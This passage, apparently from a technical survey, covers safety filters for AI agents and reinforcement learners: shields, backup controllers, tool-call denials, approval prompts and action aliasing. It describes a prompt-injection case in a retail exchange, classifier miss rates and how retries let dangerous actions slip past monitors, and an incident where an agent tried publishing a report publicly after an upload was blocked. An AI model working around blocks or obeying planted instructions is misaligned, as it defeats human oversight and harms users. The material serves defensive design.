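If the only actions are "open" and "closed", refusing "open" means executing "closed". With more actions, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues replaces the unsafe one with an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action, which may have nothing to do with the task. They therefore suggest that the agent submit a ranked list, from which the shield executes the first safe entry. If an agent ranks a train ticket for 70 above a coach ticket for 35, and only the coach ticket is within the spending limit, the shield buys the coach ticket.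 The shield needs no information about the customer's purpose, because the agent proposed that ticket itself.

The guarantee holds only while the environment fits the model. If the tank springs a leak and the water level changes in a way the model rules out, the game used to construct the shield counts as won, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. From then on the shield lets every action through, so a designer who wants it to fail closed has to add a fallback for that case.

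Writing the model used to be much of the work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool for small simulated grid worlds that generates the model with one call in the training script and computes the shield once, before training starts. It also handles chance by letting the user set a threshold for the shield, since perhaps no move is completely safe on a slippery floor next to lava. The tool can generate the model because the code of a simulated world already contains its rules, whereas someone still has to write down the rules for a real warehouse.

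### Switching to a backup controller

Control engineers usually refuse an action by switching to a second controller, an arrangement known as the simplex architecture. A complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A simple, verified one stands by. In Sha's version, the filter always rejects a command that might lead to instability and gives any other command the benefit of the doubt. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write the rule in a form close to this:

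$$u_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if the predicted state is in } S_{\text{safe}} \\ u_{\text{fallback}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Engineers can define the set of safe states in advance, which makes the check fast. The filter can instead simulate the backup controller at every check, as some barrier-function filters do, but this takes more computation.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can stabilise, so that the secondary one can always take over.

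Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that in the traditional Simplex design the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. This prevents rapid switching between the two controllers, but it also means that a single bad proposal ends the agent's part in the task. They found relatively little research on how to switch back. Proving in advance that the backup controller is safe is also difficult. Mehmood (2021) describes a variant, Black-Box Simplex, that avoids the need for that proof by storing a sequence of fallback commands and checking it while the machine runs.

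### When doing nothing is dangerous

Most guardrails for language models have no backup controller and only block the output. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that blocking is not always safe, because an agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle can cause a crash.

Their alternative, ReGuard, is a small language model that they trained both to detect danger and to choose a way out. It learns to estimate

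$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the distance to failure and $\pi$ is a way of acting from state $s$ onwards. For a car, $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and $V$ is the closest that the car comes to either if it steers as well as possible. If $V$ is negative, no steering can prevent a crash.

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past obstacles, and the guardrail reads a text description of the scene and steers left, right or straight ahead. Pandya and colleagues first let each recovery policy steer the whole way. They compared ReGuard with eight baselines, of which the table shows the five best:

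| Who steers | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that sees the simulator's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on single actions, with labels based on the exact state | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on single actions, with labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

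The other three baselines, also general-purpose language models, reached the goal in 22 to 23% of runs. Newer models may well steer better without special training, so the gap between ReGuard and the untrained models is less informative than how close ReGuard came to the policy with perfect information.

Pandya and colleagues then used the guardrails as filters on three language-model agents of different sizes. One filter was a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, which they retrained for driving. Its only response to danger was to stop. It had the lowest failure rate, but the agents reached the goal no more often with it than without a filter.

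The scoring explains this. Suppose an unfiltered agent reaches the goal in 30 runs out of 100 and crashes in the other 70. If a filter ends each of those 70 runs just before the crash, the failure rate drops to zero but the success rate stays at 30%. Pandya and colleagues call this cheating, because the filter shuts off the simulation, whereas a real car would keep moving. ReGuard, by contrast, raised the success rate of all three agents.

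The shopping test gives much weaker evidence. An agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing items before checkout, and the test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven of them. So did GPT-4o, without special training, while three smaller Llama models each succeeded with four or five. One cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent could remove at most five. An unfiltered Llama agent removed the wrong ones and checked out at $118.98, while ReGuard reduced the total to $40.94.

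Refusal would do better in a real shop than this set-up suggests. A filter could block the $118.98 order, and the customer would lose some time but no money. The test also scores only the total, not whether the customer wanted the items that were left, so an agent that removed a pair of shoes and kept the laces would pass.

### Acting early enough

ReGuard itself refuses any action its monitor doesn't approve, and a fallback policy takes over. The driving results are therefore evidence for refusing with a good fallback and against refusing without one.

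Sometimes a fallback is also better than an action close to the proposed one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. There was no reason to keep the correction small, because the pilot was unconscious and the commands no longer reflected any intention.

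The manoeuvre worked because the system started it in time. The vehicle with limited brakes from the clamping examples needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. A filter that checks only half a second ahead detects the danger 5 m from the line. Full braking is still the right fallback, but it starts too late, and the vehicle crosses the line at about 7 m/s.

Pandya and colleagues found the same effect when they gave their LlamaGuard filter a proper fallback. The fallback policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered the whole way, but as a fallback it barely improved the agents' success rate. The monitor had learned only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often handed over control when a crash was already unavoidable. ReGuard did better because its monitor and fallback policy learned together, and the monitor could account for what the fallback could do.

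ReGuard's monitor still flagged only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover, because it overestimated the fallback's abilities. A designer can make the monitor more cautious, but it will then also refuse more actions that would have turned out fine, as the water-tank shield does at 94 litres. The designer has to run the fallback from the states in which the filter would hand over control to find the right setting. Testing the monitor and the fallback separately would not have revealed the problem with LlamaGuard, whose fallback drove well when it had control from the start.

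## The case for handing the action back

A designer has to choose a fallback before knowing what the agent will be doing when the filter uses it. That works for a car, because steering clear of an obstacle suits almost any journey. But no single substitute suits every train ticket that exceeds the budget. The best alternative might be a coach, a later train or a larger budget, depending on why the customer is travelling. The filter's rules cover only the spending, while the agent has the customer's request and can look up timetables, and the customer knows how much the trip matters. The argument for handing the action back is that the agent or the customer should choose the alternative.

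The ranked list that Alshiekh and colleagues suggest for their shields also lets the agent choose the replacement, but the agent has to think of alternatives to every action before it knows which ones it will need. If the system rejects an action instead, the agent has to replace only that one, and it can look up information such as coach times before choosing.

Handing the action back also lets the customer change what is allowed, for example by raising the budget or giving a missing confirmation, whereas clamping and refusing treat the allowed set as fixed. Sankar and colleagues describe a retail exchange in which an attacker has planted instructions in a tool's output to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. The filter denies the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the account. The agent then asks the customer, and the reissued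 call goes through. The filter accepts a confirmation only from a separate, trusted screen, so the agent can't get a call approved just by claiming that the customer agreed. Handing back therefore doesn't require trust in the agent, as long as the filter checks each new proposal as strictly as the first.

### What the message contains

If the agent in the budget example proposes to pay 70, the filter can send back more or less detail:

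| Message | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|
| "Call not executed." | Guess whether the problem was the amount, the payee or a missing confirmation. |
| "Over budget." | Look for something cheaper, without knowing how cheap it has to be. |
| "Over budget: 40 units remain." | Look for a ticket that costs 40 or less. |
| "Over budget: 40 units remain. Pay 40, or ask the customer to raise the budget." | Take up one of the suggestions, or reject both. |

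A suggestion to pay 40 contains the same number as a clamped payment, but the agent can decline it.

The feedback that Sankar and colleagues send includes a formal record of the rules that the call broke, with the evidence, and a hint in plain language, such as an instruction to ask the customer for confirmation. Their proofs cover the decision to deny the call but not the hint, so a correct denial could come with bad advice.

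An error message is useful only if it reaches the model. Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. *Tools* (2026), a page of the protocol's current specification, distinguishes two kinds of error. Protocol errors include calls to tools that don't exist, while tool execution errors include out-of-range values. Under the specification, applications should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call, but passing on protocol errors is optional. One sample message reads "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025." This gives the model the rule and the current date, which it needs to choose a valid departure date.

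The specification used to list "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under execution errors, which left it ambiguous on this point. The proposal that changed it, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, explains that applications caught protocol errors themselves, so the model never saw what was wrong. In the coding tool Cursor, a model would typically send a date in 2024 when the user had given only a day and month, and then repeat the same request three times. The formal description of the tool's inputs could specify the format of a date but not that it had to be in the future, so it couldn't prevent this mistake.

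Numerical limits work the same way in the protocol's software kit for Python. According to its guide, *Handling errors*, the kit rejects an argument that breaks a declared limit, such as a maximum of 50, before the tool's code runs. The kit returns an error that the model can read and correct, rather than lowering the value to 50.

### How many retries

The filter in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to run three checks on each proposed tool call, looking for missing or unsuitable arguments, skipped required calls, and redundant calls. It combines any objections into a single message, such as "Missing required parameter user_id", and the agent revises its plan. The filter allows two retries before it alerts a person. Without a cap, an agent could keep proposing variations indefinitely.

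The check for skipped calls catches a problem that clamping can't fix. An agent may create a calendar event without first looking for conflicts, and changing the event doesn't make up for the skipped step. Skipped calls made up 46 to 48% of the failures of Claude Opus 4.5, the benchmark's highest-scoring model.

With the filter, that model succeeded in 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without it, and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed. Random variation between runs can't explain much of this, because it would have turned about as many successes into failures as the reverse. But the failures in this benchmark were mistakes, not attempts to get past a limit, so the agent had no reason to resist the correction.

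*OSGuard* also allows two retries, on 45 desktop tasks where a plausible shortcut does some damage. In one, the user asks the agent to save a presentation as `pre.pptx` on the desktop, where a file with that name already exists. The safe solution is to keep the old file and save the new one under another name. A filter that returns an explanation of the problem lets the agent choose that name.

The filter made little difference overall. Without it, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and two runs ended because the agent had used up its retries. Without the filter, one of those two had been unsafe and the other had succeeded safely. One other unsafe run became a safe success. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be chance, but the filter clearly missed most of the problems. The model behind it, Gemini 3 Pro Preview,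 correctly classified only half of a sample of 58 actions from such tasks. A newer model might do better, but a message to the agent can't help with an action that the filter lets through.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar design for a coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier (here a language model that judges whether an action is dangerous) replaces most requests for the user's permission. When an action is denied, the agent is told to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over, and if nobody is there the process ends. The session limit catches an agent that never reaches three in a row because it mixes blocked actions with permitted ones.

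When an agent can retry, a wrongful block usually leads to one more attempt instead of ending the session. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a test on real traffic, which would mean an average of two wrongful blocks in a session of 500 harmless actions. If the first block ended the session, only about 13% of such sessions would finish.

Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. The classifier missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a test set of 52 real cases. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent with three attempts would get one through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since similar attempts tend to get the same verdict and most agents will look for a safer route. This is still a reason to allow few retries when the filter relies on judgement. An exact check, such as comparing a payment with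 a balance, doesn't have this problem.

### The options on a commercial platform

UiPath sells software for automating office work, including a platform for building agents. Its documentation, *Custom guardrails*, lists four things a filter can do when a tool call meets the developer's conditions:

| Option | Effect | Effect on a payment of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the event with a severity level. | The account pays 70. |
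| Filter | Removes chosen fields from the tool's input or output. | The request goes out without the amount, for example, and probably fails. |
| Block | Prevents the tool from running. The developer must supply a reason. | The account pays nothing. |
| Escalate | Sends the case to a person through a separate app. | The person decides. |

None of these options lowers a number to its limit. UiPath warns that removing critical information may make the agent perform worse, and that blocking a tool can make it fail. Escalating avoids both problems but takes up someone's time. The developer can apply a guardrail before or after the tool runs, but for a payment, only checking beforehand helps.

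### Asking a person

Under the Model Context Protocol's specification, a person should always be able to deny a tool call. The July 2026 version makes it easier to wait for the person's answer. Previously, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, servers commonly kept a paused process open while the person decided. A server can now reply that it needs input and attach a value that identifies the unfinished request. When the person answers, the application sends the request again with that value, and any copy of the server can continue the work.

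The account may change before the customer confirms. The customer might approve a payment of 40 an hour after it was proposed, when another purchase has reduced the balance to 10. In Sankar and colleagues' design, a confirmation is therefore valid only once, and only for the exact proposal and account state that the customer saw.

Even a careful reviewer can miss the problem if the approval request shows only the next step. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer may not notice that the file contains raw invoice rows.

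*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. Each of the 80 volunteers used one of the four to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
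| Description and exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version quotes the user's restriction word for word and takes the details of the action from a trusted record instead of the agent's account. It also states the combined effect of the steps so far, with links to the evidence. Its advantage over the plain log could be chance, since the two differed by only 10 approvals out of 120. Extra information had a clearer benefit, but it doubled the time per decision. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take almost two hours.

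### Approval fatigue

Few people spend long on a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when a request gets their attention.

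Anthropic also commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But the lower stakes don't obviously explain the decline over a session.

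Reviewers did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants had no professional software background and supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who judged each action separately let about 40% of the seven through. Bad requests were far more common than in Anthropic's test, which may have kept people alert. They are usually rare in real use, so Anthropic's lower detection rate is probably the better guide.

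Many users stop reviewing actions. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

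*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a preference. A user who clicks "allow" 20 times may just be tired or short of time, and a filter that learns from those clicks to approve the 21st request automatically could allow an action the user doesn't want.

Asking users to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who judged every action, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

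### When waiting or explaining is unsafe

A car moving at 10 m/s travels about 160 m in the 16 seconds that a quick approval takes. Even if the agent needs only one second to propose another action, the car travels 10 m in that time. The usual solution is to take a fallback action, such as braking or hovering, that stays safe until the approval or new proposal arrives. A drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts. For the train ticket, the agent might reserve a seat without paying, but the reservation could expire before the customer replies.

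A message can also reveal too much. "40 units remain" helps an honest agent, but an agent under an attacker's control would also learn exactly how much it can take. Similarly, a bank wouldn't want to disclose the amount that triggers its fraud checks. The filter can name the broken rule without giving the limit, and log the details for the operator. The agent may then need more attempts, and it may still find the limit by trial and error.

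An agent that knows an action's purpose can also choose a worse alternative. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Publishing would have served the purpose as the agent understood it, but it was more dangerous than the upload. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

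The main reply to approval fatigue is to ask people less often. A filter can let the agent sort out minor problems and refer only irreversible or costly actions to people, with stronger warnings, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. The filter then has to recognise those actions reliably, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the budget example, the agent can search for cheaper tickets on its own, and the filter needs to involve the customer only when someone has to raise the budget or accept a coach instead of a train.

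## What clamping hides from a learning agent

A learning agent's reward depends on the executed action, and clamping turns many different proposals into the same executed action. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

Suppose the vehicle is again 10 m from the line, where the filter limits it to 5 m/s, but now carries a fragile load and the best speed is 3 m/s. Each step earns a reward of $-(v-3)^2$, where $v$ is the executed speed.

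| Proposed speed | Executed speed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 0 |
| 4 m/s | 4 m/s | −1 |
| 6 m/s | 5 m/s | −4 |
| 8 m/s | 5 m/s | −4 |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s | −4 |

An agent that proposes 4 m/s can discover that 3.9 is slightly better and 4.1 slightly worse, and gradually work its way to 3. An agent that proposes 8 m/s gets a reward of −4, and it would get the same reward and the same next state for 7.9 or 8.1, because clamping makes the vehicle drive at 5 m/s each time. These results give the agent no reason to lower its proposal or to avoid proposing 20 m/s.

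The agent can find a speed that earns a better reward if it explores widely enough. Most learning algorithms add random variation to the proposals, and an agent that varies them by several metres per second will sometimes propose less than 5. An agent that varies them by only half a metre per second around 8 will never propose a speed that low.

Aliasing doesn't reduce the reward if the best allowed speed is the limit. If the vehicle carries parcels and the reward rises with speed, 5 m/s is the best it can do, and proposals of 6, 8 and 20 m/s are all clamped to that speed. The agent hasn't learned where the limit is, but it doesn't need to while the filter is there. Aliasing becomes a problem when the best action is well inside the allowed set and the agent's proposals are outside it.

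### Actions with several numbers

When an action consists of more than one number, clamping removes only part of the information. For the two chargers that share a 100 kW cable, proposals of 70 and 50 kW, 65 and 45, or 80 and 60 all become 60 and 40. These proposals differ only in how far the total exceeds the limit, so the agent can't learn that it is proposing too much power. It can still learn how to divide the power, because a proposal of 75 and 45 becomes 65 and 35, which may earn a different reward.

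The derivative of the projection formula shows the same thing. For proposals that break a single limit with weights $a$, it is

$$\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial u} = I - \frac{a a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For the chargers, every entry of this matrix is 0.5 or −0.5. Raising the proposal for one charger by 1 kW raises its executed power by 0.5 kW and lowers the other's by 0.5 kW. Raising both proposals by 1 kW has no effect. The matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that it maps some changes in the proposal to zero. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the rank from the optimality conditions of the quadratic program.

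Clamping generally hides differences between proposals in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the allowed set. Where limits meet, it hides differences in more than one direction. If the first charger may also draw at most 60 kW, a proposal of 90 and 50 kW becomes 60 and 40, as does a proposal of 85 and 45 and every proposal close to these two, so the agent can't learn about the split either.

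### Where the learning signal disappears

Aliasing affects training whether the developer treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy, but Markgraf and colleagues show that the learning signal is lost at a different point in each case.

When the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm does not account for it. The critic, which predicts the return, learns a value for each proposed action. Proposals of 6, 8 and 20 m/s are all clamped to the same speed, so they lead to the same reward and next state, and a perfect critic gives them the same value. The critic's slope with respect to the action is therefore zero above the limit, which makes the policy gradient zero there. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

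With the filter in the policy, the critic only values executed actions. It can correctly predict that driving slower than 5 m/s would be better. But the algorithm wants to adjust the proposal, so it has to work backwards through the filter:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\;\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial u}\;\nabla_{u^*} q(s,u^*)\right]$$

The middle factor is the derivative of the filter, which is zero for the vehicle whenever the proposal is above the limit. Researchers call this the zero-gradient problem. For a proposal of 8 m/s, and counting only the immediate reward, the numbers are:

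| | Filter in the environment | Filter in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which the algorithm evaluates the critic | 8 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Slope of the critic there | 0 | −4 |
| Derivative of the filter | not used | 0 |
| Resulting push on the proposal | 0 | 0 |

The push is zero in both cases, but the zero in the left column depends on a perfect critic. A real critic is a neural network fitted to a limited number of samples. It may extend some of the slope just below 5 m/s to speeds just above it, which would push the agent in the right direction. The filter's derivative is exact, so it has no such error to correct the agent. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage when the filter is part of the policy.

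One example used a critic for a single state of a simulated quadrotor, where the best action was inside the allowed set. The policy started outside the set and was allowed to improve for 50 steps. Without a filter, it reached the best action. With the filter in the environment, the policy's proposals never entered the allowed set, and clamping them did not produce the best action. With the filter in the policy, the proposals made no progress perpendicular to the boundary.

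The result was different for a robot with an obstacle between it and its goal, where the best allowed action was on the boundary of the allowed set. When the filter was part of the environment, the policy settled on a forbidden action that the filter turned into the best allowed one, but the policy got stuck at a corner of the allowed set when the filter was part of the policy itself.

### The same best result, and sometimes the same training

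Despite these differences, the best achievable return is the same whether the filter counts as the end of the policy or the beginning of the environment. Either way, the policy proposes an action, the filter turns it into an executed action, and the environment responds. The agent can also take any allowed action by proposing it. Markgraf and colleagues prove this equivalence, but they caution that it offers little practical guidance for continuous actions, where training rarely finds the best policy.

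For some algorithms, the training is identical too. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) uses a policy that draws its proposals at random and a critic that values states rather than actions. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid s)\right]$$

where the advantage $\hat{A}$ measures how much better things went than the critic predicted for that state. The algorithm makes a proposal more likely if it led to a better result than expected. It never needs the slope of the critic with respect to the action, so it doesn't have to differentiate the filter either. From the same starting parameters, A2C makes exactly the same updates in both arrangements.

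This doesn't remove aliasing. Proposals of 6, 8 and 20 m/s still have the same advantage, so A2C gets no signal favoring 6 over 20. It gets useful information only when some of its random proposals fall below the limit.

### Charging the agent for the correction

The usual remedy with the filter in the environment is an intervention penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - w\,\lVert u - u^* \rVert^2$$

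Here $u$ is the proposed action, $u^*$ is the executed action, and the weight $w$ scales the penalty for corrections. With $w = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.5 for a proposal of 6 m/s, 4.5 for 8 m/s and 112.5 for 20 m/s. The total rewards are −4.5, −8.5 and −116.5, so the agent now does better by proposing a lower speed. Once its proposals are below 5 m/s, the penalty is zero and the ordinary reward leads it to 3 m/s.

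A fixed penalty of 2 per intervention would not have this effect, because all three proposals would then earn −6. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents with a proportional penalty often did better than agents with a fixed penalty or no penalty.

The penalty also changes the agent's goal to earning reward while avoiding corrections. An agent that could hit the limit exactly in every state could still propose the best allowed action without penalty, but an agent whose proposals vary has to aim lower. Suppose the reward equals the executed speed, and each proposal is 1 m/s above or below the agent's target with equal probability. Without a penalty, the agent can aim for 6 m/s and always drive at 5 m/s. With $w = 0.5$, its best target is 5 m/s and its average speed is 4.5 m/s. With $w = 2$, its best target falls to 4.25 m/s and its average speed to about 4.1 m/s.

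The right weight also depends on the units. The penalty for a correction measured in kilometres per hour is about 13 times as large as for the same correction in metres per second, so a weight that works for one machine may not work for another that uses different units.

A reward penalty doesn't fix the problem when the filter is part of the policy. The penalty changes the critic, but the algorithm still multiplies the critic's slope by the filter's derivative, which is zero. Developers instead add the squared distance between the proposed and filtered actions directly to the policy's loss, which bypasses the filter's derivative. This term moves proposals towards the boundary of the allowed set but no further, and it doesn't account for later steps.

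Markgraf and colleagues propose training another critic to predict all future penalties from the proposed action. This critic can steer the agent away from an allowed action that would lead to many corrections later, so it can also move proposals into the interior of the set of allowed actions.

### What happened in the experiments

Markgraf and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used two algorithms, A2C and TD3. TD3's policy outputs one definite action, so it depends on the critic's slope. They trained each version seven times and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

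The table gives the mean returns for TD3, and values closer to zero are better. The results for the modified versions use the best of the four weights, which somewhat overstates their performance.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With distance term | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
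| Robot with obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without modifications, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on every task except the pendulum. Several training runs with the filter in the policy never converged, while all the runs with it in the environment did. This fits the expectation that an imperfect critic reduces the effect of aliasing.

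Two remedies were tested for the in-policy version: a distance term and a penalty critic. Returns varied widely between runs, but in statistical tests the in-policy version with at least one of these remedies matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task. The penalty critic worked better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building, where good performance and safety mostly go together. The distance term worked better for the robot, whose best allowed action is usually on the boundary, so there was nothing to gain from moving further inside.

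Training with the filter in the policy took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long because the software had to differentiate the projection. The robot's increase was at the low end because its projection problem is the simplest. Markgraf and colleagues consider the unmodified environment version a strong baseline, especially where a suitable penalty is hard to find.

The results also show that the penalty can change the agent's goal. On the building task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the filter's interventions from an average of 17 to zero, but the agent managed the building worse, and its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the quadrotor, by contrast, a weight of 2 cut the interventions from 194 to 46 and improved the return.

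For the pendulum, TD3 hardly ever triggered the filter, so the penalty had little to fix. It lowered the return at every weight, down to −45.5 at the highest weight. A2C on the same task triggered the filter 170 times on average and scored −177. A penalty with a weight of 0.5 improved this to −24.6, but a weight of 2 improved it to just −156. The distance term gave returns between −7.1 and −8.0 at all four weights.

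For the robot, a high penalty weight didn't even reduce interventions. With A2C, they rose from 57 to 100, and the return fell from −19.5 to −56.1. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of balancing performance against safety, and to how well A2C already did without a penalty.

### When filtering costs nothing

Many researchers have assumed that a filter must limit what an agent can eventually achieve. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this isn't so under certain conditions. Let $\varphi(s,u)$ be the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes $u$ in state $s$, and let $Q$ be the value of an executed action. Then

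$$\sup_{u}\; Q\big(s,\varphi(s,u)\big) \;=\; \sup_{u' \in A(s)} Q(s,u')$$

where sup means the highest value the agent can reach or approach. On the left, the agent may propose anything, and on the right, it may choose only from the allowed set $A(s)$. The two sides are equal because the filter always executes an allowed action and never changes a proposal that is already allowed. Training with the filter therefore has the same optimum as training an agent that respects the limits by itself.

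The proof holds however the filter corrects a forbidden proposal, so it gives no reason to prefer either clamping or switching to a fallback.

The filter has to be as permissive as safety allows. It may intervene only when an action would take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. The vehicle's filter is stricter than this, because its cautious rule allows only 5 m/s where 8 m/s would still be safe. If 8 m/s is the best speed there, the agent loses some reward however well it learns.

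Training must also start in safe states, with bounded rewards and rules that don't change over time. The developer has to keep the same filter after training, since an agent that has learned to propose 20 m/s is only safe if something reduces that speed to 5 m/s. Finally, the learning algorithm must meet its usual conditions for convergence, which include sufficient exploration. An agent that only proposes speeds between 6 and 20 m/s doesn't explore sufficiently, because the vehicle always drives at 5 m/s.

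The theorem is therefore compatible with aliasing, because it describes what the agent can achieve in the long run, while aliasing affects whether and how fast a particular training run gets there. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work.

The experiments tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive round a circle without hitting anything, with five training runs per method. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check whether a fallback could still bring the car to a safe stop, and it allowed no violations during training. With this filter, the agent's final return roughly matched that of an unfiltered agent on the goal task and exceeded it on the circle task, where the filtered agent also learned faster. A likely reason is that the filter kept the car from wasting time driving into walls. These filters replaced unsafe actions with a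 fallback rather than clamping them, so the experiments don't show how much aliasing slows an agent under a clamping filter.

### Training runs that never got started

Aliasing can keep an agent from learning at all, even when the filter is part of the environment. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. Their filter clamped each action using a barrier condition and a learned model of the cart. Of ten training runs without a penalty, four never learned the task. Returns in those four stayed between 8 and 32, while the other six reached about 136.

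In a stalled run, the filter turned 55% of the possible actions into the same action. The critic's value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run, so the agent had practically no slope to follow.

This is a worse outcome than Markgraf and colleagues found for the same arrangement. Kushwaha and Biron suggest that the difference depends on how much of the action range the filter collapses early in training. A critic can smooth over a small flat region next to a sloping one. If most of its early samples come from the flat region, it may learn that the action doesn't matter, and the agent then never collects the samples that would correct this.

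An intervention penalty fixed the problem. Kushwaha and Biron divided each correction by half the width of the action range so that the penalty's weight didn't depend on the units. With a weight of 0.3, all four stalled runs recovered to between 134 and 137, and the healthy runs were unaffected. With a weight of 1, one of the four recovered only partially. They chose the weight on this task and then used it for their other simulated tasks.

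### Learning from the executed action

Another idea is to train the critic on executed actions, while the agent still chooses its proposals by highest predicted value. The critic then never trains on speeds above 5 m/s, so its predictions for proposals of 8 or 20 m/s are guesses, but the agent uses them anyway. Kushwaha and Biron tried this together with the penalty. It worked as well as their own method on seven of eight tasks, but one of the ten cart-and-pole runs stalled at a return of 31. In their set-up it also made training about six times slower, because the filter had to solve an extra quadratic program for every prediction.

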